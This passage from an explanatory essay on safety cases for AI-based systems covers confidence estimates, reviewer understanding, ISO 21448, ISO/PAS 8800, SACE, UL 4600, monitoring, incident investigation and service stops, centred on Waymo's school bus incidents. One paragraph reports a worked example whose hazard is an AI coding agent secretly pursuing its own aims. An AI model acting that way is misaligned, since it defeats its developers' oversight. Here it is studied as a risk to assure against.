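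Herd and Burton also applied the method to a network they had trained to recognise German traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Accounting for the small number of signs gives a lower bound of 95.6%, and also accounting for errors in the network's stated confidence reduces it to 94%. They then varied how much of the specified range of conditions the data covered. The lower bound was about 91% at 99% coverage and about 70% at 90% coverage. They recommend assuming a recall of at most 94% as a cautious figure for planning, though the true recall may well be higher.

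### Guesses about guesses

Someone usually has to choose the trust value of 99%, and the calculation turns that choice into an estimate that looks precise. Counting half of the uncertainty as success is also a convention. If analysts counted nine-tenths of it, on the grounds that most detectors pass most tests, the estimate in the example would rise from 98.8% to 99.4%. Herd and Burton accept that further empirical work must show how well these ranges match the real statistical uncertainty.

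The calculation also depends on the analyst's list of conditions. Coverage is the share of listed combinations, such as a wet road at night, that appear in the data. If nobody listed low sun, coverage can be 100% even when the data set contains no pictures of it. The method therefore quantifies only the doubts that someone has already had.

Counting the doubts is no better. Herd and Burton describe an approach by Goodenough and colleagues that expresses confidence as the number of eliminated defeaters out of the total, such as 3 out of 5. They stress that this does not mean 60% confidence. A team could also raise its score by adding trivial defeaters and eliminating them, without addressing the two that matter.

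Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgements. For most evidence they prefer ratings of low, medium and high, though they find it enlightening to try a range of possible values. In their later *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they approach confidence from four perspectives, including logical soundness and probability.

The numbers are most useful for this kind of trial. In the recall example, the range extends below the target even though the reviewers trust the labels and pictures almost completely, so the developer has good reason to do more work before release. A range that stayed above the target would be a much weaker reason to release, because the reviewers may have overlooked a larger doubt. Engineers can also use the calculation to compare remedies. If doubt about the pictures has twice the effect of doubt about the labels, they should check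 the pictures first. Rough guesses are good enough for that comparison, but not for certifying that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### Documents that nobody understands

How useful all these records are depends on the people who read them. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) argues that safety cases began as a way to show that people understood the risks they were accepting, and that safety cases may now be losing their connection to that understanding. Companies are under pressure to release quickly, and software can generate and update much of the text.

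*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that would help developers build a safety case and update it automatically after each round of testing, and another that would help regulators check that it is complete and consistent. Automatic updates would prevent the common problem of a safety case going out of date when the system changes. But a consistent safety case can still be wrong about real-world conditions, and a manager who receives a new version every week may stop reading it closely.

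Bloomfield worries that automation could merely produce "persuasive paperwork" on an industrial scale. People tend to believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step, so a reviewer who has read a fluent argument may mistake familiarity for understanding. Bloomfield has also worked on a tool that assembles safety cases from reusable, formally stated theories, and he suggests that such a tool could free reviewers to concentrate on whether the theories are valid. He also lists reasons it might fail, including that a finished draft may discourage the discussion in which people discover problems.

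The evidence for this worry is indirect. Bloomfield relies partly on research about people learning to program with AI help, which may not apply to experienced safety reviewers. The trial in which trained physicians followed errors planted in ChatGPT's advice makes the worry more credible, because those physicians, like experienced reviewers, knew enough to disagree.

The first part of the proposed remedy is an "Understanding Basis", a structured argument that the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. It covers the evidence, the simplifications and whether they are close enough to the truth. The second is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which an individual sets out what they do and don't understand so that others can question it. Bloomfield also recommends deliberate pauses that make reviewers work through the reasoning, for example by finding the flaw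 in a plausible automated argument or defending the case without the tool's help.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turned this into a more detailed method. A decision-maker has to show understanding of the decision, its framing, the system in its surroundings and the safety argument. They should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise for each of these four, which makes 20 things to assess. At a school bus, for example, "predict" might mean saying what the car will do if the assistant's answer arrives after the signals have changed. The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Even a vague unease, like that of the junior engineer in Leong and colleagues' meeting, belongs in the register because it may point to a defeater that nobody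 has stated.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of its product code. The hazard was that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. They report that trying to justify their understanding led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They also devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to anyone, so whether people who score higher make better decisions is unknown.

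No such test can supply knowledge that nobody has. An executive may fully understand a safety case and learn from it that the engineers can't explain the detector's errors. Barrett and colleagues think recognising this inability can itself be useful. The inability would be a reason to rely on a separate safeguard or delay the release, and a confident summary might have hidden it.

### Bias and causes that are not on any list

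The people who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of existing beliefs, is therefore a serious objection to this approach. A team can write weak defeaters and refute them all, and its case will look more rigorous than one with no defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, consider sceptical debate the best defence. One way to organise that debate is to write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

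A countercase is likely to be better if its writers gain nothing from the release. Bloomfield and Rushby note that outside reviewers tend to take part only occasionally and late in the project, when changes are expensive. Bringing them in earlier would help, but they also need some power over the decision to release. NASA launched Challenger even though engineers had raised a very good defeater beforehand.

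Nobody can list an unknown cause. Bloomfield and Rushby call a safety case indefeasible when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion, and they say it loses this status if there may be doubts nobody knows about. Taken literally, this definition excludes every safety case for a learned component, because such doubts are always possible. They come close to accepting this in their later report on AI, where they rest the safety argument on simpler safeguards as far as possible.

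The objection limits what a list of defeaters can prove, but the list is still useful. Others in the organisation may know or half suspect many important causes that the decision-maker doesn't know about, and a log can bring these to light. For the rest, the team can write one general defeater: "The detector may fail for a reason we haven't thought of." No test can rule this out, so the team has to accept it openly and ask what would limit the harm if it were true. Measures such as driving slowly near stopped buses help whatever the cause of the failure.

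Leong and colleagues, Gohar and colleagues, and Barrett and colleagues all worked through examples themselves, and none measured whether recording doubts changes an independent decision-maker's decisions. Gohar and colleagues say that user studies are still to come.

Researchers could run such a study much like the trials with physicians. They could give 40 safety reviewers six release decisions each, based on real systems, three of which later turned out to have a dangerous defect. Half of the reviewers would receive the ordinary safety case, and the other half the same case with its defeaters and open suspicions. The researchers would count how often each group approved a defective system. They would also have to count how often each group rejected a sound one, because a long list of doubts might make reviewers reject everything.

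## Finding causes in service: monitoring, investigation and standards

Reviewers who approve a system despite unresolved doubts usually expect the company to settle some of them once the system is in use. The company releases the system within limits, monitors it, looks for causes that its analysis missed, and revises the system and the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that evidence from the field compensates for epistemic uncertainty, and that a safety argument must never be invalid after deployment. That is hard to guarantee, because an argument can become invalid without anyone noticing. For example, any argument that Waymo's cars wait for school buses was invalid from the day the cars received the August 2025 release, but Waymo's engineers did not find the defect until October.

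### The cycle in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, sorts driving scenarios into four areas. In a draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), area 2 contains the known hazardous scenarios and area 3 the unknown hazardous ones. Developers try to shrink both. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which move from area 3 to area 2 once found, and then change the system until the known ones are acceptably safe.

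Developers first specify what the system should do. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, they can modify the system, restrict its use, hand control to a person or make misuse harder. They then test the known scenarios, search for unknown ones and decide whether to release. The 2022 edition added a clause on operation, under which the company keeps observing the system and needs a process for evaluating and resolving the problems it finds. If a new triggering condition is discovered, the developers return to the design.

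Before October 2025, the conflict between waiting for a school bus and clearing its way was in area 3 (unknown and hazardous) for Waymo. The company's engineers moved it to area 2 (known and hazardous) when they found it. But the scenario had probably been safe until the August release, so a software update can make a familiar scenario hazardous without anyone knowing. Developers who only add scenarios to the known list will miss such changes.

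They also need to judge how much of area 3 is left. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, criticise ISO 21448 for offering no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for this. One estimate that a company could use comes from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose engineers trace 200 unplanned stops to their causes, and 12 of those causes appear exactly once. The chance that the next stop has a cause they have never seen is then about:

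12 ÷ 200 = 6%

The estimate is valid only while the software and the mix of conditions stay the same, and only if engineers can tell one cause from another. It also gives a harmless new cause the same weight as a deadly one.

Burton and McDermid's more basic objection is that a complex system will always have some unknown triggering conditions. They want systems that can absorb surprises as well as cope with foreseen events, and they think ISO 21448 concentrates too much on technical limitations. That criticism of the standard is only partly fair, because it also covers inattentive drivers, confusion about whether the automation is on, and remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions. The remote assistant's wrong answer on East Oltorf Street is therefore within its scope, though Waymo's decision to keep driving during the school run fits less easily.

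### Retraining under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies a similar cycle to the learned component. It describes a life cycle for AI safety, with its own steps for requirements, data, testing and safety analysis, and a causal model of how insufficiencies arise. Once the vehicle is in use, the company collects field data, evaluates the risk and periodically re-examines the safety argument. If the company retrains the model, it has to validate and approve the new version. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) emphasises that any modified AI system must be validated and approved again before it goes back into operation.

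Such a rule would catch a new model that performs worse at its own task. It might not have caught Waymo's August defect if the new predictions were better on average and met all their requirements. The danger came from another feature that used those predictions, and the specification leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. To find the danger, those engineers would have to know about the change and revisit their analysis.

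### Decisions and beliefs in SACE

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, work at the level of the whole system and are not limited to cars. They divide the work before deployment into eight stages, from defining where the system will operate to verifying it. To find hazards, developers take each decision the system makes and compare what is really there, what the system believes and what it could do. Part of the table for a car waiting at a school bus might look like this:

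| Bus's signals | Car's belief | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Wait | Safe |
| Active | Active | Move off | Hazardous |
| Active | Off | Move off | Hazardous |
| Off | Active | Wait | Possible obstruction |

The second row, in which the car has recognised the signals correctly, fits the defect behind Waymo's recall. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, an insulin pump that correctly registers a rise in blood sugar but doesn't change the dose.

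The final description of a hazardous scenario omits the belief, since a belief is only a hypothesised cause. Engineers can therefore design a safeguard before they know why the scenario might happen, as with a constraint in STPA.

### Indicators under UL 4600

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles from the American organisation UL, uses safety performance indicators to connect the safety case to what happens on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that an indicator needs a measured value, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an indicator by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives. For the claim that cars wait for stopped school buses, the value could be the share of stopped buses that cars pass illegally, with a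 threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the share goes above the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to respond.

Illegal passes are a lagging indicator, since the company counts them after they happen. A leading indicator gives earlier warning. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) mentions one example, the number of low-confidence classifications a component makes. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), companies that follow UL 4600 must not rely on lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later measurements from lagging ones. If low-confidence classifications fall by half while illegal passes stay level, the number of low-confidence classifications is not a good predictor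 of illegal passes.

After a violation, the company should look for the root cause and may lower the vehicles' speed, close off part of the operating area, retrain the model or ground the fleet. Ratiu and colleagues also list ways this can fail. A claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. A large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, and engineers may not identify the cause of a violation in time. They therefore propose indicators of how well the other indicators work, such as a count of serious incidents that no lower-level indicator preceded. A high count would show that the early warnings don't work, although the company would learn this only after the incidents.

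### Current editions and legal force

| Document | Edition in December 2026 | People and organisations | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Foreseeable misuse, inattention, remote assistance | Deliberate abuse, cybersecurity |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | Safety management, guidance for users | Hazard analysis of the vehicle |
| SACE | Version 1.1, July 2026 | Division of responsibility between people and system | Safety management in operation, law, ethics |
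| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety culture, maintenance, support services | Driver vigilance and handover |

The successor to ISO 21448, listed as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. In October it registered a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, whose second part will set general requirements and define the AI safety life cycle.

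None of the four is law by itself. ISO standards are voluntary, and Hawkins and colleagues offer SACE only as guidance. Burton and McDermid nevertheless regard published safety standards as the minimum for good practice when courts consider liability, so a company that ignored one might have to explain why. Following a standard also leaves open the hardest question, which is how safe the system must be. UL explains that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria, no acceptable level of risk and no rules for an ethical release decision. SACE relies on a definition of "sufficiently safe" set elsewhere.

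### Monitoring at three levels

Burton and McDermid extend monitoring to the company and the regulator, because a car's own monitor can't detect that its operator is understaffed or that the rules are out of date. Each level needs something to observe, a way to tell a real change from a passing fluctuation, and measures it can take. For school buses, indicators that could give a warning before anyone gets hurt might be:

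| Level | Indicator | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Technical system | Waiting cars that start to move and stop again while the signals are active | The car stays put until the signals end |
| Operating company | Questions on which two remote assistants give different answers | Rewrite the question or stop asking it |
| Regulator | Unplanned software corrections and changes to the safety case | Ask for the analysis behind them, or restrict the service |

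The first two would have to come from the company's own records. The third follows Burton and McDermid's suggestion that regulators could receive counts of updates, human interventions and changes to the safety case. They concede that leading indicators are harder to define for regulators and need more research. A high number of corrections may come from a careless company or from one that looks hard for defects, and a company that knows the regulator is counting may delay a needed correction. The regulator can therefore use the count to decide when to ask questions, but it is a poor basis for penalties.

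A regulator can also compare manufacturers. Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal in which the regulator for vehicles in use would work with a manufacturer if only its vehicles had a problem. If all manufacturers' vehicles had the same problem, the regulator would suspect the technical rules.

Monitoring at every level depends on who records the events. If a car fails to recognise a school bus, its log may not record the encounter, and the company's count will then omit the detector's failure. Cameras on the buses record events independently of the car's detector. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, attributes the many reports from Austin to the automatic enforcement cameras on its school buses, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car. A difference between the two cities' counts would therefore reflect the use of cameras more than how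 the cars behaved.

Data from one generation of vehicles is also of limited use for the next. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW uses recordings from cars already on the road to learn which scenarios occur and how often. Those cars have older sensors, so BMW still needs a separate fleet with the new sensors to find out how well the new system performs.

### How investigators find a cause

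A company investigating its own incident has the best access to the evidence and a strong interest in finding a cause it can fix quickly. An independent investigator, such as the NTSB in the United States, can take longer and also examine the company and its regulator.

Investigators first reconstruct what happened. For the pass on East Oltorf Street, they need the sensor recordings, the exact software version, the picture and question the assistant received, and the time of each message. They also need staffing records, training material and earlier reports of similar events. The timeline of the Tempe crash depended on the car's recordings.

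Several causes can fit the same sequence of events. To separate them, investigators can change one condition and see whether the outcome changes. They could replay the recording through the same software with the four passing cars removed, to see whether the Waymo car would still have sent its question. They could also show the original picture to 100 assistants, giving half of them Waymo's question and half a neutral one such as "What are the bus's lights and stop arms doing?" If 15 of the 50 given Waymo's question answered wrongly and only 2 of the others did, the wording would be a cause. If both groups made many mistakes, investigators would look at the picture instead. Such a test can't fully recreate a busy morning shift, so they would also need to know how many requests were waiting at the time.

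Developers can change a system several times before an investigation is finished. Koopman expects a final NTSB report 12 to 24 months after an investigation opens, which for the Austin incidents means between January 2027 and January 2028. If a new release came out every two months, there would be 6 to 12 releases in that time. Waymo took 18 days to get a correction to every affected car after deciding to send it out ahead of schedule. Uber had changed its software, braking and staffing before the Tempe report appeared.

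Findings about a particular software defect may therefore be out of date by the time they are published. Findings about how a company words its questions, checks its updates or responds to complaints stay useful for longer, and other companies can use them. Investigators can study an old defect only if the company keeps a working copy of the old software. UL 4600 helps by requiring companies to record which version of the system each indicator's data came from.

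The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, so investigators can identify the causes of one incident accurately and still not prevent the next. Koopman lists six recommendations, going back to 2015, for which the NTSB rated the response of federal road safety authorities unacceptable.

### Legal duties in late 2026

A 2022 EU regulation governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Burton and McDermid write that approval involves tests in set scenarios, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept, and reporting once the vehicles are in service. The manufacturer therefore has a legal duty to keep providing evidence after release.

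The EU's AI Act is broader but affects cars less directly. When it was still a draft, Burton and McDermid explained that the Act would exempt sectors with their own approval rules, although lawmakers were to take its requirements into account in those rules. The final Act kept this arrangement for cars.

For other high-risk AI systems, the version of the Act adopted in 2024 requires providers to analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks, monitor the system in use, and update the analysis with what they learn. They must report a serious incident once they have established a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. Allowing a "reasonable likelihood" matters for learned components, because a provider that had to prove the cause first might never report anything. But the Act defines serious incidents by harm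 or disruption that has occurred, so providers do not have to report most near misses.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

In the United States, NHTSA's 2021 reporting order for automated cars covers crashes, so it does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation because of a media report. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risk rather than assign blame, but the government planned to implement the full scheme only in the second half of 2027.

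### Learning on public roads

Some causes found in service come to light because a system has put someone in danger. The children who boarded the bus on East Oltorf Street had not agreed to take part in Waymo's learning process. The company gains the knowledge and the revenue, while people who may never ride in its cars bear part of the risk. Medical researchers normally need a patient's consent before they try a new treatment, but pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the street with Waymo's cars.

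A reader commenting on Koopman's article gives the usual reply, that automated cars may be worth accepting if they are much safer overall but less safe in a few rare situations. Human drivers also break traffic rules every day, and pedestrians never consented to them either. Waymo's record on serious crashes supports this argument. The United States has about one road death per 148 million km driven, or roughly seven per billion kilometres. If robotaxis halved that rate, a delay that left a billion kilometres to human drivers would lead to three or four more deaths.

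The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for a narrow restriction. Suppose Waymo had kept 200 cars off Austin's streets for four hours on each of 180 school days, and each would have averaged 25 km/h:

200 × 4 × 25 × 180 = 3.6 million km a year

Human drivers covering that distance instead would cause about one death in 41 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, and some passengers would lose a ride they needed, so the restriction does some harm. But the lives that robotaxis save elsewhere are no reason to refuse the restriction, since the cars could have kept driving outside the school run and in other cities.

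The reply also depends on the company having had no safer way to learn the same thing. Waymo later tested its cars with the district's own buses, which exposes no children to the error. Learning from errors in service is easiest to defend when no reasonable test would have revealed their causes. Even then, it is defensible only if the company looks for those causes, publishes what it finds and limits the harm in the meantime.

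### When incidents should stop the service

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the school run, and Waymo refused. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for such a decision and whether outsiders should have a say. He also suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, since a person who had illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. However, a simple count would be unfair to a large fleet, which meets far more buses than any one driver.

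A threshold can take the number of encounters into account. Suppose the company claims at most 1 illegal pass in 10,000 stopped buses and its fleet meets 300 a day. Over 20 school days it meets 6,000, and if the claim is just true, the expected number of passes is 0.6. The probability of three or more is:

1 − e^(−0.6) × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² ÷ 2) ≈ 2.3%

A company that paused the service at the third pass in any such month would do so needlessly about once in 43 school months, or roughly every five years. If the true rate were ten times the claimed one, the rule would have about a 94% chance of stopping the service within a month. The company should set this threshold before release, because afterwards someone will see each incident as an exception.

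Counting incidents makes sense while the cause is unknown. Once engineers know that the software is making waiting cars drive past school buses, more incidents add little information, and one is enough to justify restricting the service until every car has the correction. If the cause is well understood, the restriction can be narrow, covering only one kind of junction, for example, but otherwise the company has to restrict more than may turn out to be necessary, such as all driving during the school run.

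A failed correction should make the conditions for resuming stricter. When incidents continue after a fix, either the company's explanation was incomplete or the fix didn't work, so its assurance about the next fix deserves less trust. Yet a company that has stopped its cars can't collect the thousands of encounters needed to show that they now wait. Koopman points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. The drivers could stop a car that started to move off, and each intervention would give the company a recorded failure to investigate. The Tempe crash showed that safety drivers don't always watch the road, but drivers watching for a known hazard for a few hours a day are much more likely to catch a failure than an operator who waits all night for something unspecified to go wrong.
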